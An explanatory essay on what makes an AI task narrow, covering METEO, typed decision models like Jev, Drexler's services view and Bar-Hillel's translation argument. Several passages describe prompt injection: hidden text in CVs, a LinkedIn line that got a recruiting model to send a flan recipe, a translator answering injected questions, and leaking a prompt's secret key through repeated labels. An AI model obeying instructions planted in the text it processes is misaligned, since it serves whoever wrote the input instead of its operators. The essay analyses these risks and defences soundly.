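# Narrow inputs and narrow outputs in task-restricted AI systems

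## What it means for a task's inputs or outputs to be narrow

Narrow AI is the common name for software that does one job or a few closely related jobs, whereas general-purpose AI can do many. Two programs that translate English into French show why the name is less clear than it seems. METEO, which a research group at the Université de Montréal delivered to the Canadian government in 1976, received only weather bulletins. Kittredge describes it in *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada* as the first system that could take in large amounts of unedited text and return translations that normally needed no correcting. A modern online translator receives whatever users paste into it, such as a contract, a poem or a quarrel between neighbours. Both programs return French sentences, but METEO could manage with the vocabulary of rain, wind and temperature, while the online translator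 may have to determine who "they" refers to before choosing between *ils* and *elles*.

Whether the online translator counts as narrow depends on whether one looks at its job or at the range of text it handles, and published definitions mostly don't address this distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines narrow AI by its job, and its examples include both playing chess and ranking web search results, though a search engine has to rank pages on every subject. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the EU's AI Act, which places duties on the makers of such models. As a first test, the Commission takes a model to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.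 A speech transcriber whose training used ten times as many operations passes that test, but the Commission still excludes it if transcribing is all it does competently. A chess program with the same amount of training is excluded too. The transcriber has to handle anything a person might say aloud, while the chess program handles only a board of 64 squares, but the Commission's criterion does not take this difference into account. The Commission wanted conditions that firms could check easily, and nobody has an easy way to measure how open an input is.

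### Four kinds of task

A task can be treated as a function, *f* : *X* → *Y*, that assigns an answer in *Y* to every input in *X*. The input domain *X* is the set of inputs the system may receive, and the output range *Y* is the set of answers it can return. Either set is restricted when an explicit rule that a short program could check determines what belongs to it. Input is open when no rule fixes its subject and meaning in advance, as with arbitrary text or the view from a car's windscreen. Inputs and outputs can each be restricted or not, which gives four combinations.

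| | Restricted output | Unrestricted output |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricted input** | A chess program that receives a legal position and returns a legal move | A story writer that receives one of ten themes from a menu and returns a story |
| **Open input** | A spam filter that receives any email and returns "spam" or "not spam" | An open-ended assistant that receives any request and returns any text |

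The chess program is narrow on both sides and the assistant on neither, and few people would dispute either classification. The story writer is an odd case because it may draw on a great deal of knowledge about the world, yet a user can only choose one of ten themes. A tester could therefore read a hundred stories on every theme before release. The spam filter's task is output-narrow, meaning that its outputs are restricted but its inputs are open, so nobody could test it on every possible email. Most of the disagreement about narrow systems concerns tasks of this kind.

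Driving also combines an open input with a narrow output, if the output is taken to be a steering angle and a pedal position. The entry on narrow AI on the forum LessWrong gives "chess or driving" as examples, although chess has a closed input and driving a wide-open one. The entry allows for degrees of generality, and the narrowness of inputs and outputs seems to vary by degree too. A filter that sees only mail between two departments of one firm has a more open input than a chess program, but a less open one than a filter for a public mail service.

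### Permitted, expected and hostile inputs

When builders talk about a system's inputs, they usually mean the inputs they expect, which can be a small part of what arrives. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a recruiter's program that scores each candidate's CV against the requirements of a job. The builders expect employment histories, but the file format permits any text. Because the candidates write the files, they can send anything the format permits, and their stake in the score gives them a reason to include text addressed to the machine that a human reader will not see.

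The inputs a format permits, the inputs the builders expect, and the inputs an opponent can send are three different sets. For the CV program, an opponent can send nearly everything the format permits, which is far more than the builders expect. METEO's teletype line could carry any string of characters, but only weather offices wrote the bulletins, so an opponent could send almost nothing. Even so, METEO received inputs its builders hadn't expected. Kittredge quotes a bulletin from Winnipeg whose writer, faced with dangerous weather, dropped the usual telegraphic style and wrote a full sentence of warning, with a tensed verb that METEO's grammar had no rule for.

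If a chess program checks every position for legality before doing anything else, the inputs a hostile user can get it to process are the same as the inputs it permits. An opponent can still pick the most awkward legal position he can find, but he cannot get the program to process arbitrary text.

The input domain is every input the system may actually receive, including those from opponents. A builder can shrink it by checking inputs against a rule or controlling who can write them, but not just by expecting certain inputs. Similarly, a test set drawn from expected inputs gives evidence only about those inputs. Beyond them, the system may undergo what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "out-of-distribution failure", in which it stops performing its function when it meets inputs, surroundings or tasks that its training did not contain.

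### Why size is a poor guide

One possible measure of openness is the number of inputs. The LessWrong entry hints at this measure when it explains the generality of language models by the size of the domain of text. The board game Go is a good test because mathematicians have counted its legal positions exactly. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) defines a position as an assignment of "empty", "black" or "white" to every point of the board. A position is legal if every connected group of stones of one colour touches at least one empty point. On a 2 × 2 board, 57 of the 81 positions are legal. On the standard 19 × 19 board, about 2.08 × 10<sup>170</sup> positions are legal, or 1.2% of the total.

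The number of typical 280-character English messages can be estimated from how much information each letter carries. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured this by having people guess passages one letter at a time. The better they guess, the less information each letter adds. Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, concluded that ordinary literary English carries something like one bit per letter once the reader has about a hundred letters of context. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so a 280-character message carries about 280 bits, and there are roughly 2<sup>280</sup>, or 2 × 10<sup>84</sup>, typical messages of that length. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, give Shannon's lower and upper bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The upper bound raises the count to about 4 × 10<sup>109</sup>,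 still some sixty orders of magnitude below the number of Go positions.

These figures leave out gibberish, which an opponent is free to send. Counting every string of 280 letters and spaces gives about 10<sup>401</sup> messages, more than the number of positions. Since the ranking depends on how the messages are counted, it is unwise to draw conclusions from it.

The two cases differ because the rules of Go determine, for every one of those positions, including ones nobody has seen, which stones are adjacent, what a given move would capture and which moves are allowed (given the earlier positions, since a player may not repeat one). Rulesets differ on scoring, but Tromp and Farnebäck note that they leave no ambiguity about which positions are legal. A narrow task can still be arbitrarily difficult, and deciding who wins from a given Go position on boards of arbitrary size is a provably hard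 computational problem. Short messages have no comparable rules. "They moved it to Thursday" may concern a funeral, a product launch or a code word, and next month's messages will mention companies, scandals and slang that do not exist yet.

### How much an answer can carry

Outputs are easier to rank than inputs, because the number of possible answers limits how much a single answer can convey. With *N* possible answers, the limit is log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. The figures for running text use Shannon's one bit per character and his average of 4.5 letters per word, plus a space, and assume that French carries about as much information per letter as English.

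| Answer | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of *K* labels | *K* | log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits (3.3 for ten labels) |
| A whole-number score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| A span quoted from a 1,000-word document | 500,500 | 19 bits |
| A 100-word summary | about 2<sup>550</sup> | about 550 bits |
| A translation of a 1,000-word document | about 2<sup>5,500</sup> | about 5,500 bits |

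The order is not strict, since a label drawn from a million product codes carries 20 bits, slightly more than the quoted span. Typed decision models read free text and return only probabilities over options the caller has listed. They fall among the labels and scores, and their exact place depends on how many options there are and how finely the builder rounds the probabilities.

The quoted span is less narrow than its 19-bit size implies, because the system chooses only where the quotation starts and stops, while someone else chose the words. If that person is an opponent, the output may be a sentence they wrote for the system to quote.

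The big jump in how much the output can carry comes with the summary. Summaries and translations are narrow in purpose but not in form. A summary is a paragraph that could contain a false telephone number, a piece of advice or a recipe, and no short program can check that it really summarises a given document. The same is true of a translation, which carries ten times as much in this example, although a faithful translator has less freedom than a faithful summariser because the source dictates nearly everything. An argument that relies on the output being small therefore does not automatically extend to either task.

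Capacity is also a different thing from consequence. A single bit can decide whether someone gets a job interview.

### Language models and prompt injection

Many systems with small outputs now contain a large language model, which is a good part of why the subject is contentious. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to carry out tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. It works by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make such a model in stages. In pre-training, they expose it to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and it picks up broad information about whatever the examples concern. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to improve it at something in particular.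 A firm that wants a spam filter can fine-tune a pre-trained model on labelled emails, or skip that step and put an instruction in front of each email. Either way, the filter starts with far more knowledge than anyone would have thought to build into it.

Suppose an email asks the reader to pay a small customs fee on a parcel. Judging whether it is spam may take some knowledge of how customs offices collect money, what couriers put in their messages and whether people in that country pay such fees at all. For a task like this, general understanding is the ability to use knowledge from any subject to work out what an input means for the task. This definition leaves open whether a good spam filter needs that ability or can rely on suspicious addresses and telltale phrases.

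The same design is vulnerable because, as David C explains, developers join their own instructions and other people's content into a single prompt, and the model enforces no boundary between the two. A database can store a customer's name strictly as data, so that nothing typed into the name field runs as a command, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text it has. This allows prompt injection, in which text placed in the material a model processes makes it depart from its assigned task. In a harmless case from 2025, Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, suspected that software was writing the recruiting messages he received, so he added a line to his LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it for a flan recipe. According to The Daily Dot's *Can't believe this actually works* (2025), he soon received a recruiter's email containing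 the recipe.

### Two views and five questions

If the recruiter's program could have returned only "contact" or "do not contact", it could not have produced a recipe, though the line in the profile might still have changed its answer. Some people tend to hold that a bounded output keeps a task narrow, because the system can do no more than its answers can do, whatever it reads and however much it knows. Others hold that a task is only as narrow as its inputs, because answering well about open input takes general understanding, and a system with general understanding can be steered in the ways a general system can. The two groups disagree on five questions. The first is how much understanding a short answer about open input requires, given that crude cues are sometimes enough. The second is whether a translator or summariser can understand a text that contains instructions without obeying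 them. The third is how much hostile text can achieve when the output is only a label. The fourth is whether a system can recognise inputs that lie outside its task and decline to answer them. The fifth, which concerns training more than use, is whether a system that learns from open input might acquire goals of its own, even if it only ever returns a label or a score.

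## The view that a bounded output keeps a task narrow

People who think that a bounded output keeps a task narrow can accept that the system behind it has broad knowledge. The engineer Eric Drexler made the fullest argument for this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that a translation program could know more about the world than any person does and still do nothing except translate. Drexler objected to picturing very advanced AI as a mind with goals of its own. He proposed thinking in terms of services, such as translation, speech recognition or engineering design, each of which takes in a request and returns a result.

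### Why a translator may know a great deal

Translation suits Drexler's purpose because nobody can say in advance what a translator will need to know. "The pitcher was cold" becomes *le pichet était froid* if the pitcher is a jug and *le lanceur avait froid* if the pitcher is a baseball player. Drexler mentions sport, cultural references and human motives, and he thinks deep knowledge of fields such as philosophy and geophysics could improve translations too. He expects developers to have strong incentives to keep adding such knowledge, and there is no obvious point where they should stop.

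A translation program takes in one string, meaning any sequence of characters, and returns another, and then the job is over, however much knowledge it contains. Drexler calls such a task bounded and episodic, meaning roughly that each job has a definite beginning and ends with its answer. He does not mean that the range of possible answers is small. A flan recipe is also a string, so requiring the output to be a string does not restrict the program to translation.

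In Drexler's account, training a system on one task alone keeps it focused, because whatever it knows serves only that task. The developers of the translators he had in mind showed a neural network tens of millions of sentence pairs and adjusted it until its output came close to the human version. Such a network retains knowledge of chemistry only if that knowledge improves its translations. If the developers also reward efficiency, the system is penalised for any computation that doesn't help translate the current sentence. Drexler therefore treats task focus as a natural result of optimising a system for a task, not as a restraint that developers have to add afterwards.

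Drexler's evidence comes from Google's translation systems of the time. One of them handled twelve language pairs with no more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) than a model for a single pair, and did nearly as well. In the network's internal encodings, sentences with the same meaning lay close together whatever their language, and far from sentences with different meanings. Drexler infers that the encodings represented meaning in a form largely independent of any one language. If he is right, this is decent evidence that some understanding can coexist with a fixed task. It is weaker evidence about a translator with superhuman knowledge, because the systems of 2019 had little knowledge.

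Drexler also argues that nobody has to define translation formally, because the sentence pairs, the measure of error and the limits on computing resources define the task implicitly. This removes a serious obstacle, since no one knows how to write a rule that separates translations from other texts. But a boundary made of examples is clear only near those examples, and an opponent can send text that resembles none of them.

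The last step concerns strategic behaviour, which means choosing what to do now for its effect on the world later. If developers score a translator one sentence at a time, they don't reward it for anything that happens after the sentence, so Drexler sees little to gain from modelling it as an agent with preferences about the future. Even superhuman knowledge need not by itself make a system act strategically. He contrasts the translator with an autonomous corporation that maximises profit without constraint, in which the same understanding of the world could create enormous risks. Whether learning from open text might give a system goals regardless is a separate dispute. Drexler expects many other tasks to resemble translation in this respect, but he doesn't say how many.

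### The alternative of limiting what a system is taught

Four years earlier, Drexler (2015) had put more weight on a different mechanism. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, he considered how people might safely use AI systems that could already improve other AI systems but whose contents nobody could read. He proposed having one of them rewrite a learning system as compactly as possible while keeping its ability to learn whatever it was taught. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length, the measure of compactness.) This would remove most facts, such as a vocabulary, which takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach again later.

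Developers would then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner one subject, controlling and auditing everything it was taught. Drexler calls this knowledge metering. One copy might learn the structural, thermal and aerodynamic design of hypersonic aircraft without being taught any human language or any facts about politics. If developers restarted each copy from a saved state before every job, it could not build up knowledge from its jobs.

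Where metering works, it gives a firmer assurance than training does, because a system cannot misuse knowledge it lacks. But developers have to be able to tell what a system could infer from what they teach it. That may be feasible in mathematics. Drexler warned that for samples of informal knowledge about the world, the extent of what a system could infer may be "extraordinarily hard to judge". An email or a newspaper article is such a sample, so any system with open input receives one with every job.

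Metering also fits badly with how a translator would best organise its knowledge. In the 2019 report, Drexler wrote that a component for chemistry textbooks would benefit from one that had learned mathematics, and that a component for the history of chemistry would want both chemistry and general history. He expected the best divisions to be soft, and developers to choose them for efficiency rather than to restrict what any part could do. Metering is thus a natural way to build a system for a task whose inputs and outputs are both narrow. For a task with only a narrow output, such as spam filtering, his case depends on task-focused training, which he had already discussed in 2015 as a way to limit the scope for other functions.

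When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, he said that large language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single general model was now providing many of those services. He still thought the idea behind his chapter on translation held. He wrote that fine-tuning, training on human feedback and prompts for specific, episodic tasks all help to keep a language model on its task, though he described the resulting focus as "flawed, but bounded".

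This is a significant concession because the 2019 translator had learned only to translate, while a language model learns to continue text of every sort before anyone uses it for translation. Drexler himself described the model's knowledge as retargetable. A developer can retarget it with a sentence in the prompt, and sometimes the writer of the text to be translated can too. In 2026, for example, Google Translate answered questions it had been asked to translate. Drexler was also less reassuring about agents than he had been in 2019, since a model that can imitate many kinds of person could readily act out the worst of them. None of this refutes the argument that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task, but it weakens the argument that training will supply the narrowness, at least for systems that began as general language models.

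### Typed decision models

Engineers have a stricter way to bound an output, which is to stop the system from producing strings at all. Typed decision models, with their probabilities over listed options, work this way. Suppose a firm wants to sort its incoming mail. Along with each email, its program sends a question about which team should deal with it and four options (billing, technical, sales and other), each with a short definition. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes the model as a function from the text, the question and the list of options to *k* probabilities that add up to 1, where *k* is the number of options. The network computes a score *z* for each option, and the probability of option *j* is

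*p<sub>j</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*l*</sub> exp(*z<sub>l</sub>* / *T*)

The sum runs over all the options, and *T* is a constant, with larger values making the probabilities more even. With *T* = 1 and scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the four teams get 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. An email containing only a poem would also get four probabilities adding up to 100%, because the formula always divides the full probability among the four teams.

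The best-known model of this kind is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released on 15 September 2026. TypeSafe's *Introduction* lists three types of question callers can ask. Jev can choose from a list, score a text on a scale, or return a number between 0 and 1 for whether a statement is true. One request may contain many questions about the same text, and Jev answers each independently.

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida (2026), argues for the design in terms similar to Drexler's. A language model returns strings, which can be chat, code, refusals or inventions, so a program has to parse and check each reply before acting on it, and some risk of unexpected behaviour always remains. With Jev, the caller fixes the possible outputs in advance, and ordinary code determines what each of them leads to. The input can still be unstructured. Almeida also writes that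 Jev cannot hallucinate, which is true only in the sense that it cannot invent an option, since it can still confidently pick a wrong one.

The narrower claim, that the model never returns anything of the wrong type, is well founded. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) explains why. The model assigns probabilities only to the listed options and returns the most probable one, so its answer is always on the list, for any input and any weights (the numbers a network acquires in training). This is the most persuasive argument for the bounded-output view. Unlike a good test result, the type guarantee covers every possible input, including those an adversary has not yet devised, and it would hold even if training had gone badly wrong.

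On ordinary inputs, the guarantee of a valid answer makes less difference than one might expect. In *Decision Models*, Zhang and Qi (2026) gave the same 1,000 cases to eleven set-ups, some with a typed output and some that wrote their answers as text in a required format. Ten of the eleven, including most of those that wrote text, returned a valid answer every time. The other failed on eleven cases because it ran out of room while reasoning or had its answer cut off. However, a set-up that writes text could return 1,000 valid answers and still fail on another case, whereas a typed model's answers are valid because of how it is built.

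### What the typed output adds

Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, trace nearly all of the design to older work. Researchers had long turned language models into classifiers by comparing the probabilities of a few label words, as GPT-3's developers did without any training for the particular task. Others had used a grammar to restrict a model's text generation to valid answers, and a choice among listed options is about the simplest such grammar. Search engines had used models that judge a document by comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false". Passing uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model also predates Jev. Typed decision models mainly add packaging that lets the caller change the options with every request, ask many questions at once, and use the probabilities directly.

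*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) compares two ways to score options without generating text. A typed head places a marker in the input for each option and reads a number from the network at each marker. A label-probability readout takes an ordinary language model and compares how likely it is to continue with each option's name. If the typed form also made the model better at judging text, the typed head should outperform the readout when both use the same underlying model.

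Tang and Zheng looked for such an advantage in 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release, and did not find one. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 21 had left out the comparison with label probabilities altogether. Five had examined it:

- Yu and Yao gave both readouts the same underlying model, data and training budget, and each scored 0.761.
- Ren and colleagues measured how well models ranked cases, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three typed models together reached 0.974 and a label-probability readout 0.950, a difference that was not statistically significant.
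- Zhou and colleagues kept a model's weights fixed and found that reading off the option scores gave the same answer as letting the model write one, whenever what it wrote was valid.
- Xu found a typed interface no more robust to irrelevant context than a plain label scorer on the same weights, although the two faced different sets of items.
- Ibrahim and Zaki found that an untrained language model, read through the probabilities of option letters, did best among the open systems they compared.

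Five early papers can't settle the question, but they all suggest that a typed output provides speed, low cost and a guaranteed form, while the quality of the judgement comes from the underlying model and its training.

The underlying model is often general. Most of the open systems whose design Tang and Zheng could document start from a language model in the Qwen family. TypeSafe says that Jev is not a large language model, but has not published its architecture. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reports that Microsoft had a competitor to Jev on sale by 13 October. In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) describe another competitor, from their firm, Fastino Labs. It ranked first among 225 models on a public leaderboard on 22 October, with 71.5 points to Jev's 60.2. They began with a Qwen model of 27 billion parameters, had a version of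 it reason through questions at length, and trained the final model to reproduce the resulting probabilities in one step. Its output layer has 255 slots, and the software ignores any slot that the caller has not assigned to an option.

Allahyar and colleagues drew their training questions from more than 500 families of task, which is nearly the opposite of task-focused training. This shows how far the engineering version of the view has moved from Drexler's. His translator can return any string, so only its training limits it to translations. A typed decision model may have learned to do almost anything, but its interface restricts it to a list of allowed answers. That restriction is a stronger guarantee than training, but it only works for tasks whose answers can be listed, which excludes translation.

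### Passing on only values of a fixed type

A program that has to act on its mail as well as sort it needs more than a label. One approach is to divide the work between two models and have ordinary code control what passes between them. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, described such a design in 2023. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so it cannot send messages or open files. A privileged model has the tools but never sees the text.

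Suppose the privileged model prepares payments for invoices that arrive by email. The code lets the quarantined model fill in three fields: whether the email contains an invoice, the amount in cents up to €10,000, and a due date within the next year. A hostile email may get the wrong amount into the second field, but no field can hold a sentence, so the email cannot pass the privileged model an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The three fields together can carry only about 29 bits (1 for the yes or no, 20 for the amount and 8.5 for the date), but the main protection is that the receiving program treats whatever arrives in the second field as a sum of money rather than an instruction.

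The protection depends on which types the designer allows. A fourth field for the supplier's name would let instructions through again if it were a string field that accepted any 200 characters. Willison's answer was to give the privileged model a placeholder for such text. The model can have the code display the text to the user, but the text never enters the model's own prompt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues included this design in a 2025 collection of patterns for protecting AI agents. In another of their patterns, a separate model reads each document and returns something as limited as a yes or no, so that a hostile document cannot affect how the others are read.

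Drexler proposed a precursor of this idea in the 2015 report. His specialised systems would exchange only mathematical expressions or engineering specifications, through fixed interfaces. In his sketch of an automated engineering office, one component talks to the human users, others turn the conversation into a formal description of the job, and the components that do the design work receive only that description. This is much the same arrangement as Willison's, although Drexler was guarding against possible misbehaviour by the system itself and Willison against outsiders.

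### How many bits get out

The limit of log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits on a choice among *K* labels holds however much the system has read. Let *Y* be the label, and let *S* be anything the system has read or knows. Then

*I*(*S*; *Y*) ≤ *H*(*Y*) ≤ log<sub>2</sub> *K*

Here *I*(*S*; *Y*) is the information that the answer gives about *S*, and *H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* measures how unpredictable the answer is. Four labels can therefore carry at most 2 bits per call, and only if all four are equally likely. If 97% of a firm's mail goes to one team and 1% to each of the others, a label carries about a quarter of a bit on average. Someone who could control the labels might use the rest of the 2 bits.

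The limit applies to each call, so repeated calls can reveal more than a single call can. Suppose the mail sorter's prompt contains a 128-bit key, and an outsider can send emails and see which team each one reaches. Even with complete control over the labels, he would need at least 64 emails to learn the key. That would be a real obstacle if the system accepted five emails a day from each sender, but hardly a delay at five a second. Anyone relying on a small output to protect a secret also needs to limit the number of calls.

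Probabilities can carry more information than labels. Tang and Zheng report that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01, from 0.01 to 1.00, and that a question may have up to 255 options. The table shows how much information these outputs can carry, counting only sets of four probabilities that add up to exactly 1.

| What the calling program keeps | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
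| One of four labels | 4 | 2 bits |
| One of 255 labels | 255 | 8 bits |
| A yes-or-no probability in steps of 0.01 | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| Seventeen yes-or-no labels from one request | 131,072 | 17 bits |
| Four probabilities in steps of 0.01 | 156,849 | 17.3 bits |

The answer to a question with four options carries 2 bits if the program passes on only the label, but about 17 if it also passes on the rounded probabilities. Unrounded probabilities would carry more. The caller can get back to 2 bits by keeping only the label, but then loses the measure of confidence that makes these models attractive.

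The calculation assumes that an outsider can observe only the answer. One set-up that Zhang and Qi tested produces a quick first answer and then decides whether to reason further, which it did on 359 of the 1,000 cases. Anyone who can time its replies may be able to tell which cases those were, and so learn something the label does not contain.

The limit does not ensure that the label is right, because a wrong label uses no more bits than a correct one. In Zhang and Qi's test, Jev returned a valid answer in all 1,000 cases, but 62 of those answers were wrong. Tang and Zheng describe a starker result by Sun and colleagues, who swapped the names "yes" and "no" so that each option had the other's definition. The swap would not have affected a model that went by the definitions. Jev made no type errors, but its ability to rank cases correctly fell from 0.815 to 0.581, where 0.5 is guessing.

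## The view that a task is only as narrow as its inputs

People who judge how narrow a task is by its inputs rely on two older lines of work. The claim that open input requires general understanding comes from machine translation, where researchers spent decades finding out how far a program could get without such understanding. The claim that whoever writes the input can steer the system comes from computer security.

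### The box in the pen

In 1949 Warren Weaver, whose memorandum helped start research on machine translation, suggested that a program could determine the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel disagreed in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen," and then we learn that John is very happy. Any competent reader of English knows at once that "pen" here means an enclosure for small children. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could determine this, even if the only other meaning of "pen" were a writing instrument.

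He thought Weaver's rule held only for intelligent readers, who use knowledge that isn't in the text, such as the fact that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Counting associated words doesn't replace this knowledge. A program that translates "pen" as *plume* whenever "inkstand" is nearby will get "the pen was in the inkstand" right and "the inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

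Bar-Hillel pointed out that the difficulty arises before translation begins, when the reader decides which sense of "pen" is meant, so his example applies to more than translation. A program that only chose between the two senses would return a single bit, but it would still need information about the sizes of objects.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine the facts it lacked. He considered this hopeless, because the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" and nobody could list all the facts in it. A person who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them, and in 1960 nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw the inferences a person would draw in the same circumstances.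 Such problems later became known informally as AI-complete, meaning roughly as hard as building general human-level intelligence.

Bar-Hillel accepted that a whole scientific article might contain no such sentences. But as long as they appeared sometimes, a translation service that promised human quality would have to employ a person to check the output. He also warned against mistaking partial success for near-success. Suppose a program has settled sixteen words of a twenty-word Russian sentence and has three possible renderings left for each of the other four. It has cut tens of thousands of candidate translations to 3<sup>4</sup> = 81, but Bar-Hillel expected the rest of the work to take many times the effort made so far. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) counted himself among a small minority who thought that fully automatic translation would never match qualified translators, even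 on scientific and technical texts.

This was wrong as a forecast about machines. Current language models easily work out that John's box is in a playpen, because they learned the sizes of things from text that nobody had arranged as an encyclopedia. But the way the forecast failed somewhat supports the argument behind it, since the programs that finally coped with arbitrary text had broad knowledge and some ability to draw inferences from it. Drexler could accept all of this and would dispute only that such knowledge makes the task any less narrow.

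### Weather bulletins

In the 1970s nobody could supply such knowledge, so the alternative was to choose texts that did not require it. Specialists in many fields write in a sublanguage, a restricted vocabulary and grammar belonging to one subject. Lehrberger (1982), in *Automatic Translation and the Concept of Sublanguage*, stresses that a sublanguage has its own rules, some of which conflict with standard English. Aircraft manuals, for example, normally use instructions such as "Check reservoir full." Words also lose most of their meanings. In the manuals Lehrberger studied, "ball" always means a round object, never a dance, and "eccentric" never describes a person.

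If a text uses each word in only one sense, a translator doesn't need facts about the world, such as how big a pen is, to tell which sense is meant. Kittredge (1978) concluded that, in a number of subjects, a system with no representation of knowledge about the world could produce translations good enough to be worth revising.

Plotting the number of different words against the amount of text read gives a rough measure of how restricted a sublanguage is. Kittredge (1985) did this in *The Significance of Sublanguage for Automatic Translation*. One type of agricultural market report used fewer than 200 root words in 5,000 words of text, and its curve had begun to flatten. A register of foreign trademarks used more than 1,100 in the same amount of text, and its curve showed no sign of flattening. Kittredge thought it would be better to track how many grammar rules a growing body of text requires,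 but that takes far more work. Both measures describe only the texts people normally write, so they don't show what an adversary might send.

The Montreal group behind METEO, known as TAUM, settled on weather forecasts after a translator in the government's weather section suggested them. The forecasts were so repetitive that few translators stayed in the section for more than six months. Thouin (1982), in *The METEO System*, and the head of the METEO team, Chandioux (1976), in *METEO, an operational system for the translation of public weather forecasts*, describe how the program worked:

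1. The program selected messages by a code in their headings. Forecasts for regions, shipping and farmers qualified, while general synopses and ice warnings did not.
2. It split each message into units, usually sentences, and looked up every word. The dictionary gave the word's possible grammatical roles, its French translations and some labels for its meaning, such as "precipitation".
3. A parser then grouped the words in several passes. It looked first for dates, hours and temperatures, then for phrases of time and place, and finally for the weather conditions.
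4. If the groups fitted together in exactly one way, the program kept the result. If they fitted together in no way or in several, or if the dictionary lacked a word that the context did not show to be a place name, the program rejected the whole sentence.
5. For each sentence it kept, the program put the French words in order, added articles and made the adjectives agree.
6. Rejected sentences appeared in English on a translator's screen. When the translator had typed the French, the program assembled the bulletin and sent it out.

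The third step includes a small version of Bar-Hillel's problem. "Heavy rain" is *forte pluie*, but "heavy fog" is *brouillard généralisé*, so the program has to choose a sense of "heavy". METEO chose by the noun's label, which marked rain, but not fog, as precipitation. That label is a fact about the world, of the kind Bar-Hillel said nobody could finish listing. Someone could nearly finish the list for weather forecasts, because virtually every sentence belonged to one of five types: place names, weather conditions, highs and lows, the next day's outlook, and the heading of the bulletin.

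The fourth step made the output dependable. Kittredge attributes METEO's reliability to very conservative rules, under which the program never guessed at a sentence it could not fully analyse. It rejected somewhat less than 20% of its input. Most of the rejected sentences had bad punctuation, spacing or formatting, and less than 1% of a typical text departed from the usual style. According to Thouin, the weather section had to translate 18,000 words a day. METEO received about 11,000 of these and translated roughly 80% of them without help, which was half of the section's work.

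### Aircraft manuals

In 1976, before it had finished installing METEO, TAUM started on a much harder task, translating the documentation for a coastal patrol aircraft that Canada had ordered. Unofficial estimates put the documentation at 90 million words. Macklovitch's *Recent Canadian Experience in Machine Translation* (1984) recounts that four specialists would have needed ten years to translate it all, by which time the aircraft would be obsolete. Like METEO, the new system, TAUM-AVIATION, either analysed a sentence completely or produced no translation.

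The sentences were much harder for it to handle. In "Check pump case drain fitting", each of the five words can be a noun or a verb in general English, which gives a parser 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations to try. In the manuals' sublanguage, "case" is never a verb, which leaves 16 combinations, only one of them right. Long strings of nouns were harder still. Lehrberger cites "stability augmentor pitch axis actuator housing support", whose seven words can be grouped in 132 ways if each grouping joins two parts. The 70,000-word sample on which TAUM based its work contained about 4,400 different strings of nouns and adjectives.

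Some choices depended on facts about machinery. "Remove fitting and drain plug" could mean removing two things, or removing one and draining the other. A mechanic knows that people drain tanks, not plugs, but the program could rule out the second reading only if a linguist had listed, under the verb "drain", the kinds of object a person can drain. This is the same problem as the toy box and the playpen, and TAUM was entering the encyclopedic knowledge by hand. An independent evaluator estimated that one person could add no more than 450 new terms a year, at about $49 each.

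The evaluator tested the system in March 1980 on 14,000 words from the hydraulics manuals of two aircraft and a tank recovery vehicle. The table compares the results with METEO's and adds figures from Isabelle and Bourbeau's *TAUM-AVIATION*.

| | METEO | TAUM-AVIATION |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Public weather forecasts | Hydraulics maintenance manuals |
| English dictionary | About 1,200 entries, plus 300 idioms (1976) | 4,054 entries (1981) |
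| Input with no translation | Under 20% | About a third (1980 test); 20–40% of sentences (1981) |
| Human revision | Spot checks only | Normally necessary |
| Cost per word | About a third of the human cost (1976 estimate) | 18.3 cents, against 14.5 for human translation (1980) |

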